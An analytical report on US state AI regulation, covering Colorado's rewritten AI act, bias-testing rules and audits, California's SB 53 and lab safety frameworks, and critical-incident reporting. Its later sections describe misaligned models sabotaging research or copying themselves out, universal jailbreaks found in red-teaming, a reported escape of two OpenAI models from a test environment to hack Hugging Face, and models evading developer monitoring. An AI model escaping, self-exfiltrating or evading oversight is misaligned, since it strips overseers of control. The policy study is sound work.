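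The replacement then passed quickly. Senators introduced it on May 1, and supporters told a committee that it reflected six months of negotiation in a working group the governor had set up, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado Legislature Kicks Off CAIA Rewrite Race* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026).

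The 2024 act was therefore "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Companies had two years to prepare, and some may have improved their testing, but they did not have to publish the results. The pause also came before any court ruled on xAI's constitutional claims, so it remains unclear whether another state could impose a similar duty.

### The arguments over the duty

xAI's complaint contained six constitutional claims. The main one was that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. On this view, a state that makes a developer change its training data to avoid unequal results is dictating what the developer may say. The argument suits a chatbot that writes opinions better than a program that scores loan applications, and loan scoring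 is closer to what the act was about.

According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company also argued that key provisions were too vague, that the act regulated business outside Colorado, and that it violated the Equal Protection Clause. The equal-protection claim targeted the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which excluded the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The state would therefore have treated some uses of race and sex more leniently than others.

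The act's vagueness was a practical problem as well as a constitutional one. It listed twelve protected characteristics, including religion, disability and reproductive health. A developer of hiring software rarely knows these things about applicants, and would have to collect or guess sensitive information to test for bias. The results also depend on the customer, because different people apply to different employers. The same program could have a ratio of 0.9 at a hospital and 0.7 at a warehouse. Industry critics could reasonably ask how many combinations of characteristics and customers a careful developer had to test.

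The civil-rights argument for these rules is that applicants rejected by a program usually do not know that a program was involved and cannot see how it treated everyone else. Ordinary discrimination law depends on them to suspect a problem and sue. The developer can test the system once for all its customers, and if it doesn't, the same error may recur at every employer that buys the product. Nobody had to intend the hospital program's discrimination, for example, for it to affect many patients, and it took outside researchers with unusual access to discover it.

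A duty to use reasonable care does more than a documentation rule to make a company search for unknown problems, for the reasons Shavell gave about negligence. But the duty works well only if companies can tell what a reasonable search includes, and the 2024 act left most of that to future rules and court decisions. Legislators could have addressed this problem by naming the tests, but they chose to drop the duty instead.

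### What remains from January 2027

The replacement law keeps a basic duty to document covered systems for customers. The Colorado General Assembly expanded the required documentation to include instructions for monitoring the system and for human review of its decisions. Developers must also tell customers about significant updates and keep records that include version numbers and change logs. Those records could help an investigator determine which version rejected a particular applicant.

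The new act no longer requires developers to describe how they evaluated a system for discrimination. It also drops the requirements for impact assessments, risk programmes and notices to the attorney general. Developers now have to disclose only "known" limitations, while the old act covered "known or reasonably foreseeable" ones. This smaller change may matter as much, because a developer that never tests for bias will know of fewer limitations and have less to disclose.

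Other parts of the act may lead to more bias testing than its documentation rules do, provided that applicants bring cases. The act confirms that a developer can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law when a customer uses its system as intended and the result is unlawful. Courts must divide responsibility between the developer and the customer according to their relative fault. The act also voids most contract terms that would shift one company's liability for its own conduct to the other, so a developer generally can't protect itself by making employers promise to cover its losses. An employer that shares the blame will also want evidence that the developer tested the system.

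The attorney general's first draft of the detailed rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), would add a little to developers' duties. Developers' instructions would have to cover monitoring methods, including the analysis of aggregate data where appropriate, which would let a customer calculate impact ratios itself. A developer that withheld information would have to name its legal authority for doing so.

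Businesses want narrower rules. In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a proposed presumption that a program influenced a decision whenever a reviewer had seen its output and reached the same conclusion, even if the reviewer had good independent reasons (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer and privacy groups led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

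Colorado must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, according to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but enforcement may start slowly. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. xAI's lawsuit could also resume, because the April order gives the company 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, even if those rules implement a replacement law, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

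### Rules in force in Texas, Illinois and California

These three states differ mainly in what a plaintiff or attorney general has to prove and in how a company's own tests affect the case.

Texas's act requires proof of intent, so an impact ratio of 0.6 does not by itself violate it. The act's defence for companies that test also covers a company that finds a violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar standard.

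Illinois HB 3773 instead bases liability on the effects of an employer's AI, and specifically forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. It doesn't require testing or explicitly give employers credit for it. But employers are liable for discriminatory results whether or not they tested for them, which should encourage testing if workers can discover the discrimination. Employers must also tell workers about their use of AI, which makes discrimination somewhat easier to discover.

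The California Civil Rights Council's *Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to hiring software. They make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of such evidence, relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defence. The court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what the results were, and how the employer responded to them. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years.

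Under the California rules, an employer that finds a ratio of 0.6 helps its defence if it switches to a better model, but creates evidence against itself if it carries on with the same one. An employer that never tested may have to explain why. The rules therefore reduce the advantage of not knowing, though they don't specify which test to run.

| Rule | What violates it | Is bias testing compulsory? | How a company's own tests count |
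|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Missing documentation or notices; older state law covers the discrimination itself | No | Developers must disclose limitations they know about |
| Texas HB 149 | Intent to discriminate | No | Defence if testing reveals the violation |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discriminatory effect | No | No stated credit |
| California employment regulations | Discriminatory treatment or effect | No | Evidence for or against the employer |
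| New York City Local Law 144 | Using a covered tool without a recent audit, published results and notice to applicants | Yes, every year | No minimum result |

All of these except the Colorado and Texas acts apply mainly to employers, but vendors can also become liable. Workday's software screens job applications for many companies. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that an applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. California's regulations also cover agents. State rules like these have become more important since April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone.

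### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a city ordinance, not a state law, but it is the closest thing to a trial of mandatory bias testing. An employer that uses an *automated employment decision tool* to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

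The ordinance does not require the tool to pass, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it. City lawmakers relied on publicity and the threat of lawsuits under older discrimination law to make employers act on a bad result.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues, from Cornell University and elsewhere, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits, as a job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13.

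The 95 percent may include employers that did not break the law. Some presumably used no such tool, and others may have decided that their tool fell outside the definition. The city's rules cover a program only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer can decide privately that its tool is exempt and need not explain why. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

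Almost all the audits they found had impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with bad results could also have stopped using the tool, changed how they used it, or kept the audit to themselves. Any of these would have removed the result from the sample. The first two would be successes for the ordinance, but the published audits cannot show whether employers did either of these or just hid bad results.

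The method can also make a tool look fairer than it is. When a program gives scores, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 48 percent of women and 52 percent of men do, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 5 percent of applicants, that group might include 3 percent of the women and 7 percent of the men. The ratio for interviews would then be 0.43. Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

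Interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the new auditing industry suggest that auditors often could not do much better (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024, *Auditing Work*). Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Interviewees also said that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Groves and colleagues concluded that the ordinance had failed to create an effective auditing system.

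The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reviewed the work of the city's consumer and worker protection department. The department mostly waited for complaints before acting, and it received two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. It examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

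Local Law 144 created some testing. Employers commissioned and published audits that no earlier rule had required, and vendors had to assemble data on race and sex to support them. How much testing went unpublished is unknown. The law's weak results may reflect small fines and passive enforcement more than a defect in compulsory audits. But a state that copies the law would have to assign someone to check which tools are covered, because the employers whose tools would do worst in an audit have the strongest reason to decide that they don't need one.

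### When compliance stays on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar pattern in older civil-rights law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that employers responded to vague legal duties by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination policies. These sometimes improved how companies treated people, but they also allowed *symbolic compliance*, in which a company adopts policies and paperwork that satisfy a rule without changing the decisions the rule is aimed at.

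Courts can make the problem worse. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over that period to treat the existence of such policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. The judges did this without asking whether the policies worked, so companies in effect helped define what the law required of them.

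The presumption in Colorado's 2024 act carried this risk because a developer could earn it largely with documents. Any defence based on following a general risk-management standard carries the same risk. California's regulations are harder to satisfy with documents alone, because a court can examine the quality of a test and what the employer did with the result. It is uncertain whether judges will do so, and a judge with no training in statistics may be tempted to treat the fact that an audit took place as enough.

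Some compliance measures change outcomes. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) compared the diversity programmes of 708 private workplaces with their records of who became managers between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did least to raise the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers assigned responsibility for progress through a dedicated staff member, a committee or a formal plan. Training and mentoring also worked better where employers had done this.

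The study compares each workplace with itself over time, which helps rule out fixed differences between employers. But a company that appoints diversity staff may also have become more committed in other ways, and choosing managers is quite different from testing software. Still, the finding fits what went wrong in New York, where the ordinance requires an auditor to calculate a ratio but makes nobody responsible for improving it. Colorado's abandoned risk programmes would at least have required deployers to specify who would identify and reduce discrimination.

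### How far the rules reach general-purpose models

Most of these rules were written for specialised software, but employers can paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask it to rank them. Under Colorado's 2024 act, a general chatbot was exempt if its usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content, but it lost the exemption when it became a substantial factor in an important decision. Even then, the developer's duty covered only the system's intended and contracted uses, so a lab that never offered its model for hiring would have had little to test.

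The replacement's exemption depends more on what the lab permits, because the usage policy has to prohibit these decisions. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), as revised that October, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in employment, housing, credit and similar areas without human review. This may not be strict enough for Colorado, where a system can be covered even if it only guides a human decision. A lab could respond by tightening its policy, which costs much less than testing the model for hiring. It would then have to decide how much effort to put into finding customers who violate the policy.

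Labs that sell other companies access to models to build on are more exposed. The Colorado Department of Law described a company that builds an application on someone else's large language model and sells it for use in important decisions. That company would have to obtain the model developer's documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it on. But the act excludes a developer that has no actual knowledge that its component is in such a product, so a lab may owe no documentation if it doesn't know what its customer is building. The CCIA (2026), an industry group, asked for a further presumption that general-purpose tools fall outside the act where a human keeps full authority over the decision.

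Labs do test their models for social bias, but usually not in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) both report results on the BBQ benchmark, which Parrish, Chen and colleagues introduced in *BBQ* (2022). Each test item gives a short scenario and asks a question that invites a stereotype. In one, a grandfather and his grandson try to book a taxi by phone, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell, unless an added sentence supplies it. Anthropic's card also reports tests of whether the model treats opposing political views even-handedly.

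A good score on BBQ suggests that a model avoids crude stereotypes, but it is weak evidence of the model's impact ratio in hiring. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested a task closer to hiring in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They had three openly available language models match CVs to job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the comparisons, and names associated with women in 11 percent.

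Anthropic has run a test of this kind as research. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues wrote 70 scenarios in which a model made a yes-or-no decision about someone, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's age, race and sex. Without corrective instructions, Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour older people. Wording the request carefully greatly reduced these differences. A customer building a lending tool could use both findings.

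State law does not explain why labs began testing their models for bias. Anthropic reported Claude 2's results on BBQ, a bias benchmark, in July 2023 and published its study of discrimination in language model decisions that December. Colorado passed its first AI act in May 2024.

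## What do the frontier transparency laws make labs write down?

The frontier laws apply directly to the labs that discrimination rules mostly don't cover. Legislators in California and New York first tried to hold these labs to a general standard of care, but ended up requiring documents and letting the labs decide most of what to promise in them.

### The duty of care that legislators dropped

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed a duty of care on developers of the largest AI models. A company that spent more than $100 million training such a model would have had to take reasonable care to keep it from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage. Before releasing the model, the company would have had to assess whether it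 could cause such harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

Under the bill, courts deciding whether a developer had been careful would have considered the quality of its written safety plan, whether it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. A lab that tested much less than its rivals would have had a weak defence, so the better labs' practices could have become a rough minimum for the others.

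Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. He then convened a group of experts to propose another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill was SB 53.

New York's original RAISE bill of June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have banned large developers from releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It would also have required test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests. The rewritten law of March 2026 dropped the ban and followed California's approach.

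Both bills would have let a court judge a lab's testing against an outside standard. Labs could fairly object that nobody had agreed on what counted as reasonable testing for a new kind of model, and that they would find out only after being sued. Under SB 53, a lab writes its own standard, so it knows what the standard is.

The rule about repeatable test records would have affected documentation more directly than the duty of care. SB 53 has no equivalent. Its only express record-keeping rule for these documents requires a lab to keep for five years any passages it redacts before publication.

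### What a lab has to write

The California Legislature requires a lab to describe in its frontier AI framework how it "approaches" ten listed subjects. The other documents mostly summarise work that the framework describes.

| Document | What it must cover | Does the law require a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Use of national, international and industry standards | No, only a description |
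| Framework | Capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how the lab assesses them | It presupposes some assessment, which the lab chooses |
| Framework | Safeguards that follow from those assessments | No, only a description |
| Framework | Review of assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | No, only a description |
| Framework | Use of outside assessors | No, only a description |
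| Framework | When the lab updates the framework, and when a changed model needs a new report | No, only a description |
| Framework | Security of unreleased model weights | No, only a description |
| Framework | Response to critical safety incidents | No, only a description |
| Framework | Internal governance | No, only a description |
| Framework | Risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | It presupposes some assessment, which the lab chooses |
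| Transparency report, all frontier developers | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | No, only basic facts |
| Transparency report, large developers | Summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework | Only those the framework promises |
| Summary for the state, large developers | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | No particular test |

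A test becomes compulsory when a lab promises it in its framework. Suppose one lab writes that two outside groups will test every new model for its ability to help make a pathogen, and another writes that it assesses biological risks using appropriate methods. Both frameworks cover the required subject. If both labs then cancel their outside tests to meet a release date, only the first has violated its framework.

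Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) found that SB 53 aligned only partially or vaguely with ten principles for governing AI, and called the law "foundational but limited".

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A lab could therefore violate this ban with a false claim in a blog post or a voluntary safety policy, even if neither is part of its official framework. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

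A lab must publish its transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. This rule doesn't cover models that only the lab's own staff use. For those models, the lab must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. They may be the most novel of the required documents, because labs were already publishing system cards but reported on risks from internal use much less regularly.

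Labs must review their frameworks at least once a year. They can weaken a promise, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

New York's additions do not require labs to run any specific safety test either. The ownership statement helps officials identify the responsible company but requires no work on the model. The new office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, will also oversee large developers and publish yearly reports on them.

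### Anthropic's two safety policies

AI companies had been writing safety frameworks for more than two years before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with such policies. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document to comply with SB 53 instead of using their existing policies, which the law could have made enforceable.

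Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. Anthropic was the first major lab to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also describes how Anthropic sorts models into risk tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic wrote that much of the framework reflected practices the company had followed for years, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue as a voluntary policy.

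Anthropic's older policy promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would put a specified safeguard in place or pause. The compliance framework has risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes in companies' safety policies and has campaigned for stronger ones.

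The voluntary policy then weakened too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, and Gallagher reports that it dropped the core promise to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its own safety thresholds. The new version contains sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. By July, Anthropic had updated it to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

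When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop labs from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped a commitment in a document that SB 53 did not require it to follow.

### What OpenAI copied and what it left out

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and also summarises the company's compliance with the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

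OpenAI copied much of the technical content of its new framework from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new framework restates the old "High" and "Critical" levels for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons as Tiers 2 and 3, in almost the same words, but it does not keep the old consequences of reaching those levels.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
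|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes harm above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Cyber "High", now Tier 2 | Requires security controls, protections against misuse, protections against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use, and contributions to cyberdefence | Requires "appropriate" mitigations, with none specific to the tier |
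| Cyber "Critical", now Tier 3 | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No promise to halt; OpenAI does not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| AI that improves itself | Specific thresholds, such as a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Part of broader loss-of-control tiers, which compare the model with human experts |
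| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers |
| Outside experts | Consulted on risks and safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |

The new document allows development to continue where the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that OpenAI could refuse to allow it otherwise. But outsiders would find it much harder to show a breach of this rule than of the old promise to halt.

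The legal document is also broader in some ways. It sets a much lower threshold for harm and covers loss of control as a separate risk, and SB 53 gave OpenAI a reason to make both changes. It also covers manipulation again, after OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025 (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The European code is a more likely reason for that change than SB 53, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention these risks.

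OpenAI also committed to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgment. If a lab does this properly, its staff can later use the internal record to check whether those changes have occurred.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google, xAI and Meta also wrote frameworks before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI drew on Meta's when choosing the criteria for its own 2025 framework. The records of xAI and Google show how much the precision of a promise matters.

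In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company said the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. SB 53 was not yet in force in August 2025, but if a lab today broke a numerical rule like this one in its official framework, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case.

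Google's Frontier Safety Framework is less precise, committing the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's published evaluations applied. It later added that it had run more safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the improved Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

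If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days before its safety report appeared, although SB 53 requires the report by the day of release. Google could reply that the update was not a substantial modification. The statute doesn't define that term, but it requires each lab to explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation that a lab had broken SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026.

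OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. Under its Preparedness Framework, a High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests. It solved 80 percent of the scenarios in simulated computer networks, up from 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was High, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule it out.

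The framework required OpenAI to take four measures for a model with this rating: secure it against theft, protect it against misuse by customers, contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence, and have safeguards against *misalignment* for large-scale use inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It could try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems, and hacking skills would help it succeed.

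Testers spent more than 3,500 hours looking for ways around one of OpenAI's main protections against misuse. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are methods that consistently defeat a safeguard. OpenAI planned to fix these and judged that its other protections were enough for release.

OpenAI had done less about misalignment. It monitored its staff's use of Codex models, but looked for problems only after they had happened. The company acknowledged in the card that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes.

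The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the misalignment safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the condition in future versions.

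#### Which reading is better?

The dispute depends on how a table is laid out, with the risks of a High cyber model in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The risks column includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some support. The risk column mentions autonomy only for the danger that these safeguards address. A second table also requires a misalignment report for long-range autonomy if a model is rated High in any category. That rule would add little for cyber models if a High cyber rating alone were enough to require the safeguards. But it would still matter for models rated High in biology or self-improvement, so it does not settle the question.

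The critics have the stronger textual argument. OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment", and could have put autonomy there too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 online commentary published well before the dispute, identified cyber as the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind.

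Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It concluded that the model had not shown this ability.

The system card contains evidence on both sides. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyberattacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less capable model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

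The ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a claim about its statements than against a claim that it failed to follow its framework. SB 53's good-faith exception protects reasonable statements, so it could cover what OpenAI said about complying. The exception does not apply to a failure to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework required. Courts often read an unclear contract against the company that drafted it, but they are reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. A court could take either approach to a safety framework, because the lab writes it and the state enforces it.

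#### What happened next

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Fortune asked in February, and the legal question remains open. OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework three and a half months after the allegation, and that document does not contain the disputed safeguard clause.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which made it easier to judge whether models had long-range autonomy. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that OpenAI could no longer use its February defence. Critics also began asking whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nolan had described the lab's safety commitments in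 February as legally binding under California law, but in July, with the new framework in place, called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the hack and to early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

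OpenAI also began requiring much closer monitoring when capable models used tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the work if an alert suggests a serious security violation and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

This was much closer to the protection OpenAI's critics had wanted in February. OpenAI attributed the change to the hack and its models' growing abilities, and did not mention SB 53. The rating system in its voluntary framework probably contributed, because it gave staff a reason to check whether Astra was Critical and set stricter rules for models that might be.

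### Do binding promises make labs promise less?

Gallagher argues that labs respond to enforceable promises by making weaker ones. Suppose a lab promises 20 specific checks for each model, releases ten models a year and accidentally misses 1 percent of the checks. It would break its framework about twice a year and risk up to $2 million in penalties. A large lab could easily afford that, but officials could also announce after each lapse that it had broken a safety law. Its lawyers would therefore advise it to promise only what it was sure to do. The lab would probably first drop its promises about difficult or untested safeguards.

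The two compliance documents fit this prediction. OpenAI's fits more clearly because it copied the thresholds but left out the specific safeguards and the promise to halt. The company had little technical reason to keep the definition of a dangerous model but remove what it would do about one. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI wanted to avoid legal commitments, though it may also have wanted a document that would satisfy several governments and need fewer updates.

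Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise fits less well, because the promise was in a voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both explanations, which Gallagher quotes, concern the commercial cost of keeping the promise, which a lab can face without any law.

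Karnofsky's point also applies to testing under SB 53. If a bad test result would trigger an expensive safeguard, a lab has a reason to choose an easier test or interpret the result generously. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Weakening the promise might make some labs' risk assessments more honest, but would also reduce what the labs must do about the risks. GovAI, a research organisation, makes a related argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company would not keep, but worried that other labs would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

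Defenders of the transparency laws can reply that even a vague promise is public, so customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with other labs' promises and ask for something better. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, urged Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause and to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Gallagher also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to choose the right standards.

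Publicity works best when a lab has promised something specific. In the Codex dispute, outsiders could compare one clause of OpenAI's framework with the company's description of its monitoring, and OpenAI had to explain the difference. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, they could have called the promise weak but would have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken it. The Future of Life Institute's criticism has had limited effect so far, since Anthropic has no legal duty to respond.

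California may still get more specific documents without passing a duty-of-care law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices the state has yet to make.

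## Which failures must labs report, and what has reporting changed?

A lab writes its framework and transparency reports before it knows how a model will behave in use, so the frontier laws also require labs to report certain serious failures to the state. These reports could alert officials to dangers that testing missed and give labs a reason to watch their models more closely. But legislators defined the failures so narrowly that OpenAI did not have to report the best-known AI safety failure of 2026.

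### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three laws require frontier developers to report a *critical safety incident*. The California Legislature listed four kinds in SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly and New York's legislators, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copied the list almost word for word:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
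2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A frontier model gets out of control, and this kills or physically injures someone.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

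Under the first and third items, labs must report a failure only once someone has been hurt. The second item is less clear. Its natural reading requires harm above the catastrophic threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but a lawyer could argue that smaller harm also counts if the danger behind it could have caused that much, as with a major cyberattack that someone stopped early. Only the fourth item clearly covers an event that has harmed nobody.

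The whistleblower protections in the same California act use a wider definition, which also counts theft of model weights that causes only property damage. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't affect what the lab must report.

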